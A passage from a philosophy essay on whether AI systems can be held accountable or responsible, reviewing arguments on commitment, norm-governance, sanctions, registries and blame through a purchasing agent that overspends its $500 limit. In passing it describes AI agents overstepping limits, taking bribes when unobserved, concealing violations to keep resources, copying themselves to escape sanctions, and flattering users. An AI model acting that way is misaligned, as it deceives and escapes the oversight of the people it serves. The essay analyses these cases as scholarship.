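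If this is right, it affects institutional accountability as well as blame. Bovens's definition requires the actor to explain and justify its conduct. A system that cannot assert anything cannot do this, even if it produces sentences in answer to the forum's questions.

But Sparrow and Flenady start from the premise that AI systems are not responsible, which they describe as a near consensus, and work out what follows for testimony. Using their conclusion to show that AI systems are not accountable would therefore be circular. They do give a reason for the premise. People tell remorse from mere irritation by a person's face, voice and bearing, and they cannot do this with a machine that has no expressive body. Sparrow and Flenady grant that this reason is controversial and say that their main argument does not depend on it.

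What the argument needs, then, is an independent reason for thinking that AI systems cannot undertake commitments. Several other authors have tried to supply one. With their help it runs as follows:

1. An agent is answerable for a statement or an action only if it undertook a commitment in making the statement or performing the action.
2. To undertake a commitment, an agent must do more than produce words that others can treat as one. It must take the commitment as its own, so that the commitment constrains what it says and does later.
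3. Language models produce the words but do not take commitments as their own.
4. Therefore, language models are not answerable for what they say or do.

Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, defends premise 3 by distinguishing *norm-sensitivity* from *norm-responsibility*. A norm-sensitive system follows norms and adjusts when somebody points out a violation. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms bind it, and treats its claims as its own commitments. In Leighton's view, language models are only norm-sensitive. A model told that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, will apologise and correct itself, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. It may also reason its way to opposite answers to the same moral dilemma on different days, with no sign that it needs to reconcile them. Leighton does not think that written-out reasoning or a stored memory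 changes this, because both only add text that influences the next output, and a model can retrieve an earlier statement without being bound by it.

The fresh conversation is not an entirely fair test, because it removes the model's record of what it said. If a man with severe amnesia contradicts what he told you an hour ago, that doesn't show he never meant it. A fairer test would show the model both statements and ask about the conflict. If the model then withdraws one of them, Leighton can say that this too is a learned pattern, with nobody acknowledging a mistake. But the evidence for premise 3 would then come from a view about what the model's internal processes can amount to, rather than from the model's inconsistency.

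Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues directly from those processes. He holds that commitment requires *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about something for the system itself and not only for those who interpret it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this is not choosing, because randomness does not make anyone the author of the result.

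Keshet is right about randomness, but a defender of AI agency does not need to rely on it. Developers can remove it by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet himself agrees that free will does not require indeterminism. He has to show that the process that produces the probabilities cannot be a way of responding to reasons. He says that it consists of statistical correlations, but a description of someone's neurons would not mention reasons either, and it would not follow that she had none. Functionalists think that mental states consist in their causal roles. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not establish that a system's states mean anything to it. That may be so, but it only leaves machine commitment unproven and does not rule it out. He also writes that sampling plays no part in training, but developers now sample answers from the model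 and score them during post-training.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day language models are not cooperative speakers, and so cannot make assertions of the kind that transmit knowledge by giving one's word. When people share knowledge this way, the speaker ideally has *discursive respect* for the listener, meaning she is disposed to give the listener's goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. In a joint enterprise this respect calls for respect in return, and anyone who accepts it without returning it is taking advantage. If a model had discursive respect for its users, they would therefore owe it the same. Almotahari thinks they plainly do not, because a user who closes a browser tab while a model is still answering doesn't owe it the apology or explanation they would owe a friend they walked away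 from in mid-sentence.

The closed tab may instead show that users owe a model nothing because they cannot hurt it, whether or not it gives their goals the right weight. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe present-day models no discursive respect because being slighted cannot harm them, and that if it could, his reasoning would support counting them as cooperative speakers. His argument then depends on whether a model can be harmed, which makes it closer to Véliz's and less of an independent argument about commitment.

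The best objection to the argument from commitment probably comes from Brandom's own theory. He thinks commitments and entitlements are social statuses. Someone may consider herself a good chess player, but whether she counts as one depends on the players whose judgment she respects. If status depends on recognition, people might start treating AI systems as bearers of commitments without having to change anything inside the systems. They could keep a record of what each system had claimed, hold it to those claims, and stop relying on it when it could not defend them.

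The reply is that recognition has to be mutual. On Brandom's view, a speaker has authority only if she accepts other people's authority to challenge her. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people's exchanges with language models are one-sided in this respect, since the human does all the assessing and bears all the responsibility. He says that undertaking a commitment depends on having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences. Such a position is not a capability, so no behavioural test could detect it, and a more powerful model would be no closer to having it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system this position. If they could, then current institutions, and not only the nature of the systems, explain why AI systems cannot now undertake commitments.

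AI agents have also weakened one point in Sparrow and Flenady's case. One reason Sparrow and Flenady give for doubting that ChatGPT has the concept of red is that it can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. An agent that drives a car or spends money does act in ways that fit, or fail to fit, what it says. Sparrow and Flenady hold that it still could not be held responsible for failing to stop, but that is the point in dispute.

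### One score for every value

The arguments from feeling and commitment both depend on something that is hard to observe. In the single-author preprint *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) claims to avoid this problem by proving that norms cannot govern language models because of how developers train them.

Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. "Do not output X" is a rule, and a programmer can enforce it with a filter. "Do not assert anything without sufficient evidence" is a norm, and it applies to countless situations that nobody has listed. For norms to govern a system, Sarma argues, the system must meet two conditions:

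- **Incommensurability.** The system can treat some boundaries as categorical. Crossing one is impermissible, and not just a cost that enough benefit could outweigh.
- **Apophatic responsiveness.** The system can stop what it is doing when it is about to cross such a boundary, even if carrying on has the highest expected value. The threat to the boundary must trigger the stop, not a comparison of rewards, and the stop must interrupt the process and not merely adjust it.

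Sarma gives the example of an aircraft in a storm whose instruments contradict one another. The autopilot keeps calculating the best course from readings that no longer make sense. The pilot overrides it because continuing on such readings is unacceptable, whatever the result of the calculation. Sarma adds that the alarm cannot be a form of reasoning and has to work more like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. Otherwise, whatever had corrupted the system's reasoning could corrupt the alarm too, and the system would need a second alarm to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

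Most of the argument concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings by giving each answer a single number, which serves as its score in post-training. Accuracy, politeness and safety all have to go into that one number, because the mathematical procedure for adjusting the model can only improve a single quantity at a time. The argument is then:

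1. Norms can govern a system only if it can treat some boundaries as categorical and stop before crossing them.
2. Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines all values into one score.
3. A system trained in this way chooses every output by maximising that score.
4. A system that chooses every output by maximising one score will cross any boundary for a large enough gain, and never stops but only moves to the next-best option.
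5. Therefore, norms cannot govern a system trained in this way.

In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100 points, and the system will sacrifice it as soon as pleasing the user is worth 101. Sarma adds that a system cannot be accountable if norms cannot govern it.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. The score determines how the model's weights change during training, but the reward model normally does not run when someone uses the finished model. The language model then computes next-token probabilities from its weights. Software that always picks the most probable token maximises probability at that step, which is different from maximising the reward for the whole answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but it need not produce a model that calculates scores. The finished model might contain something like such a calculation, or it might equally contain a disposition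 to refuse certain requests whatever the drawbacks of refusing. The use of a score in training is compatible with both, so one would have to examine the model to find out which it contains.

Sarma discusses a similar question about people, who are also the product of an optimising process, natural selection. The reply is that selection produced what evolutionary psychologists call adaptation-executors, creatures with mechanisms that work by their own logic, rather than creatures that calculate their reproductive prospects at every step. People eat because they are hungry, whether or not a meal will bring them more descendants. The reply is good, but it seems to apply to trained models as well. Sarma says the difference lies in *constitutive optimisation*, in which maximising an objective fully determines every internal step. But this assumes that trained models work like that, which premise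 3 was supposed to establish.

Another reply in the preprint is that the human brain has prefrontal mechanisms that can override the pull of reward, whereas any representation of a norm inside a language model ends up as a number that helps to select the next token. But any system that does one thing rather than another, presumably including the brain, has a last step that determines which it does. A number at that step does not show that the system weighed the norm against other values earlier.

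Premise 4 is also too strong. Suppose a score consists of user satisfaction, from 0 to 10, minus 100 if the answer breaks a certain rule. The best answer that breaks the rule scores −90, and the worst answer that keeps it scores 0, so a system that always maximised this score would never knowingly break the rule. Sarma objects that an infinite penalty would be mathematically unstable, but a finite penalty is enough when the possible gains have an upper limit. If the system is unsure whether an answer breaks the rule, it will still trade the risk of breaking it against satisfaction. With these numbers, it would accept a risk of just under 10 per cent to raise satisfaction from 0 to 10. But people with absolute principles also take risks of this kind, as when someone who would never knowingly kill an innocent person drives to work despite the small chance of a fatal accident.

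One can also question premise 1. A convinced utilitarian weighs all considerations against each other and would break any promise if enough welfare depended on it, but her friends can still hold her accountable for the promises she breaks. Sarma might answer that the utilitarian still has the capacity to treat a boundary as categorical, even if her theory tells her never to use it. The condition does capture something about understanding particular norms. An employee who weighs "never spend more than $500" against a good discount has not understood the word "never".

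As evidence, Sarma points to known failures of language models. They tend to agree with users' false statements, and cleverly worded requests can get them to do what they usually refuse. Models with no categorical boundaries would fail in these ways, but so would models whose training had instilled such boundaries imperfectly. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because Sarma holds that outside observation can establish that the alarm is absent but never that it is present. On that view, even a long record of good behaviour could never count decisively in a system's favour.

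### Which future machines the arguments would exclude

None of these authors shows that machines could never be accountable. Véliz's argument would apply to any machine without feelings, however intelligent. She allows that machines might one day have feelings, though she suspects they would need bodies similar to ours. Sparrow and Flenady's own reason for denying that machines are responsible would exclude any machine without an expressive face and body, even one that had feelings. Fenoglio thinks greater capability could never make a system a bearer of commitments, but leaves open that new institutions might.

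The other arguments depend more on present designs. Almotahari writes about present-day models, and Keshet's argument covers systems that learn by predicting the next token and generate their output by sampling. Leighton says that better training will not supply the missing self-awareness, but restricts the claim to current architectures. Leighton says these lack a stable way of identifying earlier reasoning as their own, treating it as binding and resolving conflicts with it, which an engineer could at least try to build. Sarma claims to cover every system whose steps all maximise an objective, regardless of scale or date, but leaves open whether a different design could do better. If premise 3 is wrong, Sarma's argument may not even apply to today's language models.

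### The overspend on this view

On this view, the owner of the firm can reasonably complain about the $740 order, but not to the purchasing agent. Even if the agent replied to the instructions with "I will keep the total under $500", it did not promise anything. Its message about the discount and the lack of paper is a clue to what happened, which the owner should check against the order log and the supplier's prices. The owner should not count the message as a justification unless a person is prepared to defend it. If the agent apologises, nobody has acknowledged a fault. Taking away the card is a sensible precaution but not a punishment, because the agent loses nothing it values.

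The three arguments give different accounts of what went wrong. Véliz would say that the limit was never a reason for the agent, because it does not care whether the firm runs out of money. The argument from commitment implies that the agent never bound itself to the limit. Sarma would expect the agent to have traded the limit for the savings, but that explanation would be wrong if the software had simply failed to add up the total. A human buyer who made the same mistake could admit it, feel foolish and resolve to check the total next time. The agent can produce the same words, and with a corrected program it will check the total. On this view, however, it has not admitted a mistake. An owner who wants someone to admit one will have to ask the company that sold the agent, or consider whether they themselves were wrong to give it the card.

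## The case that accountability needs no understanding

The firm's owner may only want the next order to come in under $500, whether or not anyone admits a mistake. In that case, it is enough that the owner's response to this order changes how the agent handles the next one. Several writers think that accountability is largely a way of controlling and improving conduct, and that a party can be accountable without understanding why its rules exist. They hold this view for different reasons and do not all mean the same thing by "accountable".

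### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that software can be a moral agent even if it has no mental states. They think disputes about what counts as an agent drag on because people describe things at different levels of detail without saying so. A *level of abstraction* is the set of features someone chooses to observe in a system, each with a range of possible values. Floridi's later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature* gives the example of three people discussing what is probably a car. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, a mechanic mentions the replacement engine and worn leather, and an economist mentions its market value and the price of spare parts. All three descriptions can be true, and which is best depends on what one wants to know.

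Whether something is an agent also depends on the level. If we observe only that a system has effects on its surroundings, a person and an earthquake come out alike. Floridi and Sanders therefore add three criteria:

- **Interactivity.** The system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy.** It can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which its state changes.

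In Floridi and Sanders's main example, a hospital security camera shows two entities, H and W, looking after a patient. One is human and the other is artificial, but the recording doesn't show which. Both record the patient's condition, adjust the room temperature on their own initiative, and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. H then kills the patient, whereas W cures her. Floridi and Sanders count an action as moral if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count anything capable of such actions as a moral agent, so both H and W qualify.

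To judge such an agent, people set a threshold on the features they observe. The agent counts as good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Floridi and Sanders think this is especially informative for software, where the features are often numbers. For the purchasing agent, the feature could be the order total and the threshold $500. An order of $740 would violate the threshold. Reaching that verdict requires no theory of the agent's mind, though the people who set the threshold still have to understand what it is for.

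### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders separate responsibility, which depends on intentions and other mental states, from accountability, which requires only that the agent be the source of the good or evil. They therefore do not think that W deserves praise. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child treats the search as a game, so it is not morally responsible for the rescue. On their view it is still a moral agent, because it is the source of something good.

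Floridi and Sanders also propose responses to artificial agents that do harm, modelled on what societies do to human wrongdoers. Their counterpart to mild censure is "maintenance", which means monitoring and modifying the agent. The counterpart to isolation is moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and the counterpart to capital punishment is deleting it without a backup.

This relation is much thinner than the one Bovens defined. H and W do not have to explain anything to anyone, and no forum weighs any defence they might offer. "Accountable" here means roughly that the agent is the right thing to trace the harm to and to act on. It is easy to agree that this requires no normative understanding, but hardly any philosopher who thinks accountability requires such understanding would deny that software can be accountable in this sense.

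The three criteria may also be too easy to meet. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that the tentacles of an octopus satisfy them, and he rejects the view that existing AI systems are agents in a way comparable to human beings or other organisms. The verdict can also change with the observer. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to examine whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The user of a language model sees a system that picks up new habits during a conversation, while its developer sees fixed weights processing a longer and longer input, with no apparent change of rules until the next round of training. By these criteria, the same system could be an agent to its user and not to its developer. Floridi and Sanders can accept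 this, since they hold that agenthood depends on the level of abstraction, but it makes it hard to say whether the system is accountable to both.

### Learning what gets punished

Maintenance is something people do to an agent from outside. A more demanding proposal is that an accountable agent should be able to learn from the consequences it faces. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) define *normative competence* as the computational ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions in response. Philosophers usually use the term for the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons.

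The definition rests on a model that Gillian Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. The model is meant to explain how a group of self-interested agents could have stable norms. Hadfield and Weingast ask why people would go to the trouble of punishing others and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. Once a group reliably punishes the same behaviour, self-interest is enough to make its members avoid it.

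The model first requires a *classification institution*, which is whatever labels behaviour in a group as punishable or not. A court can do this, and so can gossip and mockery in a small band of foragers. The second requirement is *third-party punishment*, in which people who were not wronged penalise the offender, following the shared labels rather than their private sense of right and wrong. The penalties are often mild. For example, traders may refuse to deal with a merchant who has a reputation for breaking contracts, even if he never cheated them.

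Punishing others has downsides for the punisher, and why people do it anyway is an open question. They may have an inborn taste for it, or there may be a further norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people also punish to signal that they still support the existing order, which might otherwise collapse. The last two explanations require only agents who pursue their goals and take expected downsides into account, so Hadfield and colleagues think the model can apply to software.

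They also give a mathematical version. An agent enters a community without knowing its classification scheme (a function that labels each action in each situation as permitted or forbidden) or how others will respond to violations. It starts with beliefs about both and updates them as it receives feedback. The agent is competent to within some margin ε if, across the range of communities it might enter, it does at most ε worse than an agent who knew the rules from the start, counting sanctions as losses. Suppose a buyer who knows a firm's rules would achieve a value of 100, and a newcomer achieves 93 because the firm twice sends its orders back. The newcomer's shortfall in that firm is 7. If an agent can discover a rule only by breaking it, some shortfall is unavoidable. This is one reason Hadfield and colleagues want new institutions that an agent could consult before it acts.

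The difference from the reasons-based definition is clearest when nobody is watching. Hadfield and colleagues describe an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A supplier that has been delivering late offers to transfer money to the agent's own crypto wallet in return for a new contract. An agent with what Wallace calls reflective self-control can see that taking the money would betray the retailer, which is a reason to refuse even if nobody will ever find out. An agent that can learn only from sanctions has no such reason if there is no risk of discovery. In a trade where everyone takes bribes and nobody objects, it would learn to take them too.

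Hadfield and colleagues see this problem, and they ask for *normative compliance* as well as competence. A compliant agent follows the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They measure compliance by counting how many more punishable actions the agent takes than it would if it followed the community's norms, giving later actions less weight. A bribe adds to the total even if it stays secret. They compare the ideal to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame, even if no one actually blames it.

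This brings them closer to the reasons-based view than their definition of competence suggests. They still differ from it because their agent has to predict how the right institution would classify an act, which it could do accurately without any view about whether the classification is good. It would follow a pointless rule as reliably as an important one. They also have a different aim from the philosophers who write about blame. They want AI agents to take part in economic life without undermining democracy, and they do not claim that a competent agent is a fitting target of resentment. But if accountability is mainly a way of controlling conduct, they have described the capacity an accountable agent would need. A psychopath who dreads prison also has this capacity, and courts convict psychopaths without first asking whether they can feel remorse.

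### Obligations that a community confers

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer on things, often to solve a practical problem. They think it is a mistake to look for the property that makes something a person. A community can confer only the parts of the bundle it needs, such as "sanctionability without suffrage".

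Their main precedent comes from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Courts therefore allow claimants to sue the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship understood anything. If nobody appears to defend the ship and satisfy the claim, the court can seize it and sell it to pay the judgment.

Leibo and colleagues think some AI agents will create the same problem in a worse form. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, no responsible person can be found. They would make the agent itself *addressable*, whether or not it is conscious, by giving it a stable registered identity so that others can find it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. In their example, a man names an AI system as the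 executor of his will. His family needs to know whether the system will be faithful to his values, consistent, hard to manipulate and good at managing assets, and none of this depends on whether it consciously forms intentions.

The ship shows that liability doesn't require understanding, but it is a poor example of accountability because it gives no account and its owners bear the loss when the court sells it. The law is acting against the owners through their property. If an agent has no owner, the law can't act against anyone in this way. Seizing the agent's funds would still compensate victims, which is important, but it wouldn't show that the agent is accountable, since a court could also compensate them from an abandoned bank account.

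The purchasing agent has an owner and a vendor, but Leibo and colleagues argue that an accountability gap can still arise, because the people behind an agent may say that they neither controlled nor foresaw what it did. They suggest borrowing from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set up a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and was liable only up to its value. An AI agent might similarly have to carry registered capital or insurance. A deposit of $1,000 would cover the extra $240. The precedent shows how to pay for the damage, but it is no evidence that an agent can be accountable without understanding, since Roman slaves were people who understood their obligations.

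### What holding an agent to account would be good for

If usefulness is the test, it matters which benefits people hope to get from holding someone responsible. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, surveys the benefits philosophers have proposed. She does not argue that anyone should blame machines, since she assumes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible and is sceptical of human blame as well. But some of the benefits she surveys require a target who understands, and others don't.

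Daniel Dennett thinks the point of holding people responsible is to reduce wrongdoing without imposing too great a burden. The threat of punishment deters people because most of them are at least approximately rational, so an agent needs only to be sensitive to penalties and rewards. McGeer and Manuel Vargas think praise and blame make people more sensitive to moral reasons, which requires a target capable of acquiring that sensitivity. Blame meant to elicit remorse requires a target who can feel it, but blame meant as protest may not.

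Gogoshin also describes a less obvious benefit, which is that when people react to one another's conduct, they find out where they disagree about what they owe each other and adjust their expectations as circumstances change. The wrongdoer's understanding helps with this, but other people can learn a lot without it. Taking responsibility for oneself is different. Elinor Mason thinks people can and should take responsibility for some things they did not fully control, such as their biases, because they value their relationships with others. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for an agent that values no relationship.

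Wallace objects that theories like Dennett's reduce our practices of holding people responsible to rewards and punishments. This is a serious objection when the target is a person, who could have understood a reason but was given only a threat. It has less force when the theory is applied to software. If the software cannot understand reasons, relying on incentives deprives it of nothing, and if it can, the argument that it lacks understanding was wrong.

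Cranefield and Oren show how both control and the revision of norms might work in practice. In their earthquake story, the operator also tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often. The next day is very cold, and one of them crashes. An inquiry finds that its battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone was a gift from a warm country, and the operator sends every drone a corrected check. A few days later, several drones break down for lack of maintenance. This time the operator's supervisor finds the operator at fault for not consulting a technician. People and machines answer questions in the same process, and its main result is better procedures.

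Cranefield and Oren set out, stage by stage, the abilities an agent needs to take part in such a process. Before acting, it should prefer plans it could defend later, for instance because they follow best practice. While acting, it has to keep what they call a *trace*, a record of the situation at each decision, the options it considered, the one it chose and why, and the result. When someone asks for an account, it must select from the trace, since few people could read all of it. It then has to answer "why" questions and "what if" questions, such as what it would have done under a different rule.

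The party asking the questions needs abilities too. It should know what counts as good enough. A taxi driver who estimated 20 to 30 minutes to the airport doesn't have to answer for taking 25, even if 20 was possible. It should also separate fault from remedy. A contractor who followed every safety rule may have no case to answer, but a tribunal may still recommend new precautions. Following the researcher they cite on public services, Cranefield and Oren list sanctions as just one remedy, alongside putting the failure right, paying compensation and guaranteeing that it will not happen again.

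Engineers could build most of this with explicit norms and plans, and nothing on the list involves guilt or concern for others. The agent must record its reasons, but in a system with written rules this can mean recording which rule it applied. Cranefield and Oren present this as a research agenda, not a description of existing agents.

### A sanction or a repair

A sceptic can accept that all these measures are useful but deny that they hold the agent to account. Restricting or retraining a model looks much like recalling a car to repair its faulty brakes, and deleting a model looks like scrapping the car. Floridi and Sanders themselves call their mildest response "maintenance".

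A sanction is a burden that someone imposes because a norm was violated. The sceptic can therefore object that a measure taken against an AI system may not burden the system, and that people may be taking it because something is faulty, not because the system violated a norm.

Leibo and colleagues write that sanctions deter, may satisfy people's desire for justice after a harm, take a faulty system out of use, and correct it. A system that has nothing to lose can still be removed or corrected, but deterrence works only on an agent that anticipates the penalty and acts to avoid it. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, and that giving them property rights would let us deter them as we deter people and corporations.

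An agent with $1,000 in its account would be no easier to deter than an agent with nothing if it had no tendency to protect the money. Deterrence does not obviously require feeling, although on the sentience view that Véliz defends, an agent that cannot feel could not value its money. If the purchasing agent is supposed to keep the office stocked all year, losing the card would prevent that. An agent that took this into account would avoid actions likely to get the card taken away, much as a company considers possible fines when it plans. The owner could test a particular agent by telling it about the penalty and seeing whether it overspends less often. Even if it complies only because it learned from human writing that people comply when threatened, the owner has still got the compliance they wanted.

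Giving an agent a stake also has a drawback, because an agent that acts to keep its card has an incentive to conceal overspending as well as to avoid it. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that a highly competent agent might break the rules in ways that are hard to detect. Human wrongdoers conceal things too, but some confess out of guilt, which an agent that responds only to penalties will not do. A forum that depends on the agent's own explanation, as the firm's owner largely does, might therefore learn more from questioning an agent with nothing to lose.

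Whether the measure responds to a violation depends largely on whether the agent's answer makes a difference. A recall of brakes doesn't depend on any answer from the brakes. In the earthquake story, however, the supply robot's answer leads the operator to change the rule about requesting maps and leave the robot's obedience to its rules alone. The operator asks whether the rule the robot cites justifies what it did, and a bad justification leads to different consequences. An engineer who reads an error log also responds to what it contains, but need not ask whether it justifies what the machine did.

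This seems to me the right way to distinguish repairing an agent from holding it to account, because it makes the distinction depend on the procedure. The same retraining is a repair if the developer would have done it whatever the agent answered, and part of an accountability process if the developer first considered the answer as a possible justification. The process is worth having only if the answer accurately reports what guided the agent, which a language model's answer may not do.

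Strawson would probably still describe the procedure as managing and training, with some justification, because the robot cannot accept a penalty as its due. Defenders of this view should concede that, since they are not claiming that resentment towards the robot is fitting. They can add that human institutions often have similar priorities. A medical board that suspends a surgeon's licence does so mainly to protect patients, and it doesn't need her remorse. But before it lets her return, it may well want to know whether she understands what went wrong, because that is evidence of how she will act in a situation nobody has foreseen. Understanding can therefore matter even to a forum that cares only about future conduct, and a forum that thinks its agent lacks understanding will need other evidence, such as extensive testing.

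### Who bears the consequence

A person's name, memory, record and habits all stay with the same body and are difficult to shed, and human institutions can rely on this. Leibo and colleagues call it "identity friction", and software largely lacks it. An agent under sanction might copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as the directors of a failed company may start a new one to escape the old one's debts.

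The purchasing agent has a version of this problem even if it never tries to escape. Suspending its card doesn't change the underlying model, and retraining the model also changes other agents that use it and never overspent. Unless something carries over between sessions, the agent that places next month's order has no trace of the offence or the penalty.

Leibo and colleagues answer the first part of this by treating the agent and the model as separate layers. The agent consists of its interaction history, data, tools and connecting code. The underlying model comes from one of a few identifiable companies, which they assume are already accountable under other rules. They then sketch two ways of giving agents a lasting identity.

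In the individualist design, each agent has a permanent identifier, linked to a human operator where there is one, and a sum of money that it forfeits for violations. It must be registered to do business. A court can revoke the registration, after which other agents refuse to deal with it or risk sanctions themselves, much as medieval communities treated outlaws. In the relational design, an agent's identity consists of its roles, such as being supervised by one agent and working alongside others. When it does harm, some of the consequences fall on the agents around it. Its supervisor might lose some capacity, its peers might go on probation, and new agents of the same lineage might face closer scrutiny.

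Corporations suggest that a lasting identity of this kind is feasible. A company can replace its entire staff and remain liable for an old debt, because it is still the same legal entity. But a fine changes what a company does only because people inside it find out and respond. Similarly, a registry entry that the agent never reads would not change its conduct. The consequence has to be recorded somewhere that affects later behaviour. For the purchasing agent, this could simply be a stored note, loaded before each order, which records that the owner suspended its card for going over the limit. A note like that and a stable account provide enough continuity for the owner to question the agent about last month's order and for the answer to matter next month.

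Penalties for a whole lineage are harder to defend as accountability. Punishing people for what their relatives did is unfair because they had no part in it. Penalising a sibling agent may be just as unfair if software has interests. If it has none, the penalty wrongs nobody, but it is then hard to see as anything except a safety measure.

### What the owner should do about the 740 dollars

On this view, the purchasing agent can be accountable to the firm's owner if the owner can question it and the consequences affect what it does next. The owner had a rule, the agent broke it, and the owner can ask the agent about it. The owner should check the agent's explanation against the order log and ask what it would have done if the discount had lasted another week. If the agent read the limit as applying to each item, the owner should rewrite the instruction. If the instruction was clear, the owner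 can lower the limit on the card, make the agent ask for approval, and record the episode in its stored memory.

The developer can do the same on a larger scale by retraining the model and testing whether it overspends less often. Neither the owner nor the developer has to decide whether the agent's apology was sincere, and neither has any reason to resent the agent. If it overspends again next month despite the lower limit and the note in its memory, the owner will conclude that these consequences do not work on it, and will try stronger ones or stop using the agent.

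## The case that AI systems can be responsible in some senses only

An owner who suspends the agent's card but doesn't resent the agent is treating it as responsible in one sense but not in another, and several philosophers think this is the right attitude. Watson and Shoemaker hold that responsibility takes different forms. If they are right, an AI system could meet the conditions for one form and not for another, and there would be no single answer to whether it is responsible. But the philosophers who apply this idea to machines disagree about which forms fit, and some forms require very little.

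### Starting from the practice

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, asks how people can hold machines responsible. He acknowledges that his approach resembles that of Floridi and Sanders, who widened the concept of agency to include software, but he focuses on human attitudes and practices. He looks for general mechanisms for holding very different things responsible, and admits that the result will differ from the robust responsibility people ascribe to one another.

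Sanctions are one such mechanism. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we cannot punish a machine and therefore cannot hold it responsible. Tigard, crediting a reviewer, observes that we fine corporations even though it is implausible that they would respond to punishment in the right way. He also considers "bottom-up" moral development, in which a machine learns standards from experience instead of receiving them as rules. He expects sanctions to work less well on systems that surpass humans in general intelligence.

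Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) report in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that Tigard has also defended answerability for AI systems in other work. They also cite him as treating talk of a machine's indifference as mere metaphor. On that reading, people can sanction a machine and demand answers from it, but its conduct reveals no character for them to admire or despise.

Starting from the practice is difficult because people sometimes blame things that aren't responsible, as when they shout at a printer for jamming. Tigard has to explain why sanctioning an AI system is different, and the obvious answer is that the sanction can change what the system does. But as he notes, Wallace objects that accounts of punishment based on its consequences may fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else. For example, a developer might retrain a model that has done nothing wrong just to improve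 its performance. Tigard does not claim to have fully answered this objection. The accountability he establishes for machines is therefore close to the control described in the previous section, and anything more would require a form of moral responsibility that applies literally to machines.

### A taxi that runs a man over

Altehenger and colleagues think attributability is such a form. They describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit and has learned that breaking traffic rules pays when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis cannot drive around him, stopping would take time, and the passengers are deep in conversation, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit, and it has learned the same thing about traffic rules. It detects a man in the same position, registers that nobody is watching,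 and runs him over.

Travis is clearly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that if his indifference to the man's life is enough to make him blameworthy, Tesber is blameworthy too. By blame they mean a negative moral evaluation and an attitude of disapproval, without anger or resentment.

To show that "indifference" is literal here, Altehenger and colleagues adopt a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means having an *intrinsic desire* for it, one that does not depend on a more basic desire. On this theory, an agent is blameworthy for an action if the action is explained by an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The good in question need not be morality as a whole, so wanting to relieve suffering, tell the truth or avoid killing people would count. Because the theory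 requires desires, but not emotions or moral judgments, they check whether Tesber could have desires on four theories of what a desire is.

| Theory | What it is to desire something | Whether Tesber desires profit |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about | Yes, if its representations of the road and its options count as beliefs |
| Teleofunctionalist | Having a state whose function is to cause such behaviour | Yes, if design or learning can give a state its function, as evolution does in animals |
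| Reward | Having a learning system that reinforces whatever led to it | Yes, if Tesber learns from a signal that tracks profit |
| Phenomenological | Being disposed to feel pleasure at it | Unknown, because nobody has established what feelings depend on |

Altehenger and colleagues explicitly reject Véliz's claim that a being without sentience has no desires, though they do not discuss her arguments in detail. Only the last theory in the table clearly favours her claim, so her premise about valuing needs the support of a particular theory of desire. This does not refute her, since the number of theories on each side is no guide to which is true.

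The result is also harder to apply to language models. Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory, and Tesber may keep learning from profit as it drives. A language model in use normally has fixed weights and receives no reward signal, so on the reward theory it is doubtful that the finished model desires anything, even if the system that trained it did. The functionalist theory suits an AI agent better, since on that theory desires depend only on what the agent tends to do. Even then, the purchasing agent's aim of restocking the office would hardly be intrinsic, because it depends on the owner's instructions. Its more basic desire, if it has one, is presumably to do what users ask.

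### Whether it could have cared

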